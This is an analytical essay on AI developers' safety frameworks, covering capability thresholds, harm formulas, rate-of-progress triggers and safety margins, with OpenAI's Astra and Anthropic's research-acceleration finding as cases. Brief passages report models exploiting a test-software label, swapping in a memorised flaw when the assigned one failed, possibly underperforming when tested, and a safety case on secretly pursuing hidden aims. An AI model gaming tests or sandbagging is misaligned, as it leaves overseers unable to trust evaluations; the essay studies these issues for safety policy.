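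OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September 2026, describes several tests that are no longer useful. The company retired two cyber tests it had used to assess the High level because models were scoring at or near the maximum. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn 41 known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting.

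Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Replacement tests may not stay useful for long either. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, was new to OpenAI's system cards. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

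OpenAI ran four biology tests for the High level. Models now refuse many of the questions, so the company also calculated a cautious upper limit by counting refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
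| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct, and on two when they were not. OpenAI thinks models may have saturated two of the three, and concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution. All four tests ask questions about laboratory work and compare the model's answers with experts', but the definition of High is about whether a novice could make a weapon, which also takes practical skill. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion.

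A low score is reassuring only if the test works. In a biology test for the Critical level, models had to pick the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target. The indicative threshold was 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and Astra, a stronger model in most respects, scored 0%. OpenAI has retired this test as well, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test software that each group had only one right answer. Astra stayed below every threshold on the new set of four Critical tests, but OpenAI describes three of those thresholds as difficult to set and preliminary. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

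OpenAI still reports that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement, the third danger in the framework. To reach High, a model must help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Astra found and fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the company's indicative threshold. OpenAI had already replaced an older set of tests, partly because models were saturating one of them and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

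### OpenAI's cyber findings from High to Critical

OpenAI's findings on cyber ability went from below High to Critical in less than a year. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High. It made the same finding about the next model in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. The later findings were these:

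| Date in 2026 | Model | Finding | What the finding triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High not ruled out | OpenAI treated the model as High and activated the safeguards for that level |
| 7 August | Astra | Critical not ruled out | OpenAI tightened security, monitored all use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical reached | OpenAI required stronger safeguards during development and before release, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions |

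In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The company wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule this out. Altman publicly stated it as fact, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards did not depend on whether the model had actually reached High. OpenAI added monitoring, trained the model to refuse harmful requests and limited its advanced functions to trusted users. A month later, it put High safeguards on a general-purpose model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

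Acting on "cannot rule out" is a sensible response to saturated tests, because proof would come only after a dangerous model existed and someone had demonstrated the danger. But some models will be restricted unnecessarily, and the threshold will depend on the quality of the tests. With better tests, OpenAI might have shown that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, or that an earlier model was already above it. A developer that tests less thoroughly could find fewer reasons for doubt, so the rule works only if developers have to show that they tested thoroughly.

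OpenAI applied the same wording differently in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In February, that degree of doubt had been enough for OpenAI to treat a model as High. This time, OpenAI strengthened its controls at once but designated Astra as Critical only after 25 more days of tests.

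Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework has an appendix of example safeguards but does not define that standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. The threshold worked as a warning, but OpenAI had not yet developed the response it was supposed to trigger.

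OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the attacks in the Critical definition, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger reinforcement-learning runs until new requirements were in place, and restarted the main one on 28 August. This delayed training substantially but did not stop all of it. Whether OpenAI satisfied the framework depends on whether the controls introduced in August already amounted to a Critical standard. Nobody outside the company can settle that, because OpenAI had not written the standard down beforehand.

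The September finding rested on better evidence than a test score. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The company's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. It could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found before, so these results avoid the main weakness of ExploitBench.

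An outside assessment by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, was more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Its own experts showed such exploits for one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results add to those only if "hardened" means less than "fully hardened". The finding is reasonable as a precaution, but it is less certain as a statement of fact than OpenAI's announcement suggests.

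Critical is also the highest level in the framework, so every more capable successor to Astra will get the same cyber classification. Under the May 2026 wording, OpenAI no longer has the unreached risk tier for cyberattacks that the European code of practice calls for. The company has since added checks that do not depend on a model reaching a new threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

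## Thresholds stated as expected harm or as rate of progress

Every capability threshold depends on an estimate of harm that its wording leaves out. When OpenAI requires safeguards for a model that could help novices make a known biological threat, it is implicitly guessing how many novices would try, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. If there are more attackers or defences weaken, the same ability becomes more dangerous, but the threshold doesn't change.

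*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a more direct approach, the *risk threshold*, which sets a limit on risk itself. The level of ability that corresponds to that limit can change. Suppose a society will tolerate $10 million a year in extra damage from a model. If 1,000 people a year use the model to attempt an attack and each success causes $1 million in damage, the total stays within the limit as long as no more than 1% of attempts succeed. If the number of attackers doubles, the tolerable success rate falls to 0.5%, so safeguards must start at a lower level of ability. If better backups then halve the damage from each successful attack, the tolerable rate returns to 1%.

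Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to base those decisions on them directly. They also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is tolerable. Companies may not have defined risk thresholds at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a policy that used OpenAI's definition of severe harm a score of 10% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because the policy attached no probabilities to the harm.

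### A formula for added harm

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put the companies' different thresholds on one scale. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*) by the probability of success (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). They subtract the same product for a world without AI, add up the differences, and scale the total by how the developer releases the model:

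added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀),

where 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it. The factor *s* is 1 for a model that any customer can use through the developer's own servers.

Their main example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They assume that, without AI, criminals make 50,000 serious ransomware attempts a year against large organisations, locking the victim's data and demanding payment. Half succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion. AI then adds 10% more attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, the rate at which the later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network. The added harm is

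0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

They repeat this for nine other kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
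| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large organisations | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of highly advanced attack | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

Publishing the model's weights doubles the total to $135.8 billion. Filtering requests lowers the total to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers lowers it to $0.32 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe, although the law's figure applies to a single incident and their totals are annual. To keep the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under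 public access.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The best-supported input is the total harm from cybercrime without AI, estimated at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti reached that figure by reviewing 27 earlier estimates and combining a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and data on security spending. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report their losses.

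The 60% success rate also has a source, but that source is a simulation with no defenders. Anterola and colleagues multiplied published estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack and got 8.4%, which would cut the two rows for large organisations from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The authors say the other numbers are their own illustrations. They chose the split between kinds of attack so that it would add up to $500 billion, and they had no data for the number of extra attempts or the effect of vetting customers.

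Some omissions make the total too low and others make it too high. The table counts only new attempts, so it leaves out existing criminals who start using AI. If they too succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, then under the general formula the row for ransomware against large organisations would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If AI defences cancelled 75% of the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

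The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year still holds. For the total to fall below $1 billion, every estimate of extra attempts would have to be about 68 times too high, so that AI increased phishing, for example, by 0.3% instead of 20%. But the conclusion also holds for weaker models. Anterola and colleagues still estimate $49.9 billion for a model that never completes AISI's simulated network, almost all of it from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. A $1 billion limit would have ruled out public access to such models too, so we cannot tell from the calculation at what level of ability stronger safeguards should begin.

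Their proposed trigger, which does not use the dollar figures, would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated network even once, within 100 million tokens per attempt and a number of attempts that testers fix in advance. No model had done so before 2026, and the authors argue that a threshold between never and sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than one at a success rate of, say, 5%.

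The threshold is meant to guard against flukes by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25%, so it would have crossed the threshold. The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

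### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not fill in the formula. Cyber analysts can check their guesses against records of break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often people attempt them, how often a complete attempt succeeds or how much harm results. Experts can estimate each quantity, but they have no outcomes to test their estimates against.

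An attacker would have to complete several stages, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each one. AI models already help a great deal with finding and understanding information. If an attacker would get through the planning stage half the time without AI, perfect advice on planning can at most double the overall chance of success. The stages that need materials and practical skill keep that chance low. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and biological design tools are making those stages easier, so the chance may not stay low.

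Anthropic ran the closest thing to a test of the whole process, a series of trials comparing people's plans with and without its models. Plans scored 1.82 times higher with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times higher with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and the company published no margins of error. A model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested. For these reasons, the results don't establish whether the danger was approaching the warning level or receding from it.

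Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated by several organisations. They describe a future trigger based on expert estimates for the practical stages, but nobody has produced those estimates yet. For now, companies have only the written descriptions of ability in their policies.

### What to compare a model with

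The harm formula and OpenAI's biology threshold both compare a model with a fixed baseline, which is a world without AI for the formula and the tools of 2021 for the threshold. The alternative is *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. OpenAI uses this idea too, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so its assessment of a model can depend on what its competitors have done.

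In the cyber example, the expected harm a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. A model at the level of Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year compared with a world without AI, but only $12 billion compared with GPT-5.5, which adds $55.9 billion by the same calculation.

Limiting only the risk that each new model adds can let total risk rise without limit. Suppose developers may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds the full 10%, the risk is about 2.1 times its original level after eight releases and almost ten times after 24, though nobody has broken the rule. A fixed limit of twice the original risk would have stopped the eighth release.

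There is still a good argument for marginal risk, because a developer controls only the difference its own model makes. If attackers can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives defenders and ordinary users of its benefits. A careful company that ignored marginal risk might lose its customers to a careless one without reducing anyone's risk.

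A developer can reasonably discount the harm from releasing a model if another available model really is as capable, cheap and easy to obtain. This reasoning fails as a rule for the whole industry because each developer can cite the others' releases to justify its own. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. A limit on total harm therefore has to come from someone who can bind all developers.

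Fixed baselines become harder to test against as they age. Testers need a comparison group that works as people did in 2021, and such people are harder to find as AI spreads through ordinary software. Once every new model exceeds the baseline by a wide margin, the comparison also stops showing whether each model is more dangerous than the last.

### Measuring the pace instead

Neither baseline helps much with automated AI research, in which models help build their successors. Such research has no single path to harm, but it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for the pace of progress.

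They start with a broad score for ability, preferably the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fit a trend line to a company's past models. The slope of that line is the baseline pace, r₀. They then compare the company's newest model with one at least three months older:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date. The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times r₀. The period used for the baseline must stay fixed, because otherwise a company that accelerated steadily would also keep raising its baseline and might never break the trend.

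Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. The result depends on which models the testers compare. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's analysis found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

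OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubled rate of progress, sustained for a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = (2 − 1) × 1.

Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because it is harder to cross, so all three leading companies should be able to accept it. But a company can cross one threshold and not the other. A company that progressed at 2.5 times its old pace for four years would gain six extra years of progress without crossing the fivefold threshold.

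### Anthropic declares its threshold met

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a doubled pace as two baseline years of progress in one year. In the policy's example, if more computing power and better methods normally improve training ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means an 81-fold improvement. This is a higher bar than doubling the staff's output. For the threshold to be met, the company must "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be plausible that automating research accounts for a substantial part of it.

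Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended the registration statement for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article whose byline also lists a bot, quotes the new text, in which Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based the determination on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

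Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 one day earlier. In that model's system card, which Zinner also quotes, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The table adds Anthropic's earlier statements from Zinner's account and from the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
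|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress is accelerating, but by less than a factor of two |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | The model's ability to speed up research is in line with current trends |
| 2 November | First amendment to the registration statement | The company may meet the threshold imminently |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold |
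| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by its pace and expected models |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's progress over several models. The September statement shows a weakness of moving baselines. If the trend is accelerating, a model can be "in line with current trends" while the company approaches a doubled pace of progress.

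Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which already made the determination plausible. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, which nearly matches the policy's definition of a doubling.

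In a separate review, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted August report, according to Zinner. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR believed that the company had since crossed it.

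In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had overlooked the possibility that progress would accelerate substantially before research was fully automated. METR asked for more *leading indicators*, which change before the pace of progress does. By November, Anthropic had acknowledged in its registration statement that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

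Basing the threshold on expectations deals with that delay, since the company can act before the faster progress shows up in benchmark scores. But outsiders cannot check expectations as they can check scores. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic expects or how much acceleration they will bring.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis. His concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but the redactions leave the company to judge whether it has crossed its own threshold. In this case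 the company reached an inconvenient finding weeks before a share sale, which makes the finding more credible. A company that wanted to avoid such a finding could use the same freedom to make a lower estimate.

### Harm or pace

A harm threshold measures what people care about, and it puts different dangers and safeguards on one scale. In the cyber example, how a developer releases a model matters far more than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. However, the $1 billion limit is 0.2% of the estimated total harm from cybercrime, and the confidence interval for that total spans a factor of ten, so even years later, crime statistics could not show whether a model had exceeded the limit.

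The rate of progress is easier to observe than expected harm because test scores and release dates are often public, but outsiders miss models that a company doesn't release. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models to the calculation raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

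A test based on observed pace can also detect acceleration only after it has begun. If a company began to improve its models five times as fast, the proposed threshold could not register the change for three months. By then the company would have made as much progress as it previously made in 15 months. It could also use the models whose scores showed the faster progress to speed up its next round of research.

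The scores do not show why progress sped up, and a large purchase of chips could have the same effect as automated research. Anterola and colleagues suggest that extra safeguards may be justified either way. They are right about defenders such as hospitals, which have less time to prepare whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting whether progress will keep speeding up. A spending boom ends when the money runs out, while automated research can produce better models that automate more of the research.

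The rate of progress is also a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is now. A company far behind the leaders could start improving five times as fast and still have no harmful models, while a leader could reach a dangerous capability at its usual pace. A change of pace is therefore a poor substitute for a harm or capability threshold, but a good reason to review one sooner. If a company updates its harm estimates once a year and its rate of progress doubles, the estimates will be as out of date after six months as they used to be after twelve.

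## How large a safety margin has to be

A developer that waits until a model reaches a standard's limit will act too late, whether the limit is set by ability, harm or pace, because it needs time to notice and more time to build the safeguard. The trigger for action therefore has to be below the *guarded level*, the level of ability at which people expect harm. The safety margin between the trigger and the guarded level must cover measurement error, ability that testers failed to bring out, and growth in ability before the safeguard is in place.

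### Growth before the safeguard is ready

Suppose a developer tests its models every *I* months, needs *L* months to put a safeguard in place, and doubles its models' ability every *d* months. In the worst case, a test finds the best model just below the trigger, *T*, and the developer carries on. By the next test, ability has grown to T × 2^(I/d). The developer now orders the safeguard, and by the time it works, ability has reached T × 2^((I+L)/d). That must not exceed the guarded level, *G*, so

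T = G / 2^((I + L)/d).

Six months is a realistic value for both *I* and *L*. Anthropic adopted a six-month testing interval in 2024, and the draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets a target of full protection within six months of a decision. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical guarded level, a time horizon of 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Guarded level divided by | Trigger |
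|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 12.2 hours |
| 4 months | 8 | 5 hours |
| 89 days | 17 | 2.3 hours |

By the same formula, a margin of factor *M* lasts d × log₂ *M* months, where d is the doubling time in months. A factor of 3.3 therefore lasts 12 months if ability doubles every seven months, but less than 7 if it doubles every four. In the second case, if the full six months pass before the next test, less than one month is left to put in place a safeguard that takes six. The safeguard would be about five months late, and models would by then be at 2.4 times the level it was meant to guard against.

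These figures are illustrative and depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that ability has a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" means something. Time horizons have one, but a test score of 60% cannot double. The second is that ability grows at a steady rate, without jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), makes only part of this second assumption. It relies on "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability makes no large jumps as long as computing power and research effort rise gradually. It explicitly does not assume any limit on progress per month, because automated research might speed it up. If the pace doubles after a developer has set its margin, the margin lasts half as long.

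General ability can also rise smoothly while a dangerous skill appears suddenly. On AISI's simulated company network, complete takeovers first appeared after only a modest rise in the average number of completed steps, so a safety margin based on that average would have given little warning.

The formula applies when development continues after the trigger. A developer that stops training until the safeguard is ready needs a margin only for the time between tests. At four months per doubling, this pause reduces the factor from 8 to 2.8.

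### Error in the measurement

A developer can compare a threshold with a test's average result or with the upper end of its confidence interval. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, accepts either, depending on the study's design, but the choice can determine whether a model appears to be below the threshold. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper end of 66 hours. If the threshold were 40 hours, the central estimate would mean that the model's time horizon could triple without reaching it, while the upper end would mean that the model might already have passed it.

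The upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate. At four months per doubling, capabilities take almost ten months to grow that much, so measurement error alone needs nearly as large a margin here as a year's growth.

When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend further testing with a larger sample. If the interval's width on a logarithmic scale shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, four times as many suitable tasks would reduce the factor from 5.5 to 2.3. That would reduce the required margin by as much as five months of growth would use up.

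A lower trigger needs a smaller allowance for error, because METR's suite has more tasks near that length. A trigger beyond the range of the tests is useless, however large the margin above it. METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours, so a developer with a guarded level of 40 hours could tell that a model was approaching that level but not how much of the margin was left.

### Ability that tests fail to bring out

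Testers can improve a model's performance with better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. This is called *elicitation*. If users later do it better than the testers did, the model will be more capable than its test results suggested.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company considered there to be a low risk of substantial under-elicitation, meaning test results well below what a model can do. An employee who worked on stress-testing its safety measures wrote more bluntly, in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Responsible Scaling Policy), that there had been "significant under-elicitation". The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation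 was unlikely to take them across. That is a reasonable defence when the margin is large, but it relies on the margin to make up for weak tests, and a model closer to the threshold would not have had that protection.

Changing the software framework altered the time horizons METR measured by a factor of about 1.5 at most. But METR compared only two frameworks, so someone who designed tools for one particular attack could probably gain more.

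METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of the gain from repeated attempts. On tasks near its 50% time horizon, the model was reliable on about a third and erratic on another third. If it can keep trying and has a way to check its answers, it should eventually solve most of the erratic third, raising its success rate from about a half to about two-thirds. METR's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and on a curve that steep, the improvement is equivalent to a horizon √5, or about 2.2, times as long. At four months per doubling, the horizon takes more than four months to grow that much.

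Refusals can also hide a model's ability. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored above or below the indicative threshold depending on how the company counted refusals.

These figures don't measure what a determined attacker could achieve with months of work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting an ability than the company puts into assessing it, and concludes that its tests must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because the company does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to elicit that ability. The allowance for hidden ability should therefore be larger for weapons and cyberattacks than for automated research.

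Testers can reduce this part of the margin by trying some of what attackers would do. Raman and colleagues want testers to have versions of a model that do not refuse, and to try improvements that others could foreseeably make, such as adding tools for cyberattacks or training the model on specialist texts about weapons. They consider this especially important before a developer publishes a model's weights.

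Multiplying the allowances of 2 for measurement error, 2.2 for hidden ability and 8 for growth lowers the trigger for a guarded level of 40 hours to about 67 minutes. GPT-5 passed that point in August 2025, yet half a year later the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was still only 12 hours. Using the full product is very cautious, because the three problems are unlikely to be at their worst together, but a developer that allows only for growth assumes that its tests have no measurement error and miss no hidden ability.

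### The margins in AI standards

AI companies' first safety policies set numerical margins. Anthropic's September 2023 policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required the company to test a model after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in method. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from further training and better tools, and called for a sixfold buffer below the next threshold.

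Fourfold growth in effective compute between tests left a factor of 1.5 from the sixfold buffer for everything else. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's later example of a normal year, that would last 2.2 months, so the company would have needed a safeguard that was almost finished.

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. It planned to design warning tests that a model would pass at least one such interval before it reached a critical level. This margin covered growth between tests but did not include time to build safeguards. If a model passed the warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests.

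Anthropic had trouble keeping to its own testing interval and safety buffer. In the same October 2024 review, it reported that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the delay had allowed better elicitation and it wanted to avoid rushed tests, but it kept the fourfold rule as an alternative trigger.

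A rule based on growth in effective compute requires tests sooner when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer must test again after fourfold growth or six months, whichever comes first. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the six-month limit comes first, after effective compute has tripled. If it grows 81-fold a year, Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, the fourfold limit comes first, after 3.8 months. At that pace, a six-month rule alone would let effective compute grow ninefold between tests.

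The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer ties testing to a set increase in compute. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These extra analyses allow the company to respond to fast progress, but the policy does not quantify "significantly", so outsiders cannot calculate the margin as they could in 2023.

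Google DeepMind has also dropped its fixed numbers. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, uses *alert thresholds*, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the company assesses it again. These thresholds express the formula's trigger in words, at least for the time between tests. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". That is the right response to a change in *d*, but the framework doesn't specify how large the buffer is or how much faster progress must become to prompt either change.

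The alert thresholds also support a claim about models that do not exist yet. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to the model's documentation, if Gemini 2.5 Pro stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. The reviewers point out that DeepMind is working to increase some of the relevant abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because they make products more useful. They want DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

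The April version also added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels. A later update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that these levels are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. They cover weapons, automated research and misalignment, but not yet cyberattacks.

The European Union's code of practice requires developers, before release, to compare each risk with tiers they have defined in advance and to quantify their safety margin, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The margin must account for gaps in the developer's tests and the risk that safeguards will fail. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, so two could comply with very different margins.

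Raman and colleagues propose setting the limit itself lower. They recommend that developers treat a "substantial" increase in risk as intolerable, without waiting for a "severe" one. For models with published weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. Neither proposal accounts for how fast capabilities grow. If ability doubles every four months, a model halfway to expert level will reach it in four months, which is less time than many safeguards take to build. Their report defines "substantial" only as more than detectable, so developers would still need to turn it into a number.

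### What a wide margin costs

A wide margin means restricting models that are still harmless. With a factor of 8 and the expected doubling time of four months, the trigger goes off a year before models reach the guarded level. If progress slows to a doubling every seven months, the gap grows to 21 months, and a company that releases a model every three months would restrict seven harmless models instead of four. Legitimate researchers would have requests refused, and defenders would lose tools that could help them find weaknesses in their own systems.

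If every detectable gain in ability triggered expensive safeguards, developers would have a financial reason to use insensitive tests. Raman and colleagues therefore want developers to investigate further when they find small gains, such as a 10% improvement in the accuracy of a model's answers, but not to treat those gains as intolerable in themselves.

When a trigger goes off early, people will argue that it was set too low, and sometimes they will be right. Google DeepMind allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. A company should be able to use what it learns from its tests, but a company that wants to release a product on time can also claim that the threshold was too low. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the European code's predefined tiers as a protection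 against this, because a developer can't adjust its tolerance just before a release decision. The protection is incomplete, since the developer also produces the risk estimate that it compares with the tiers.

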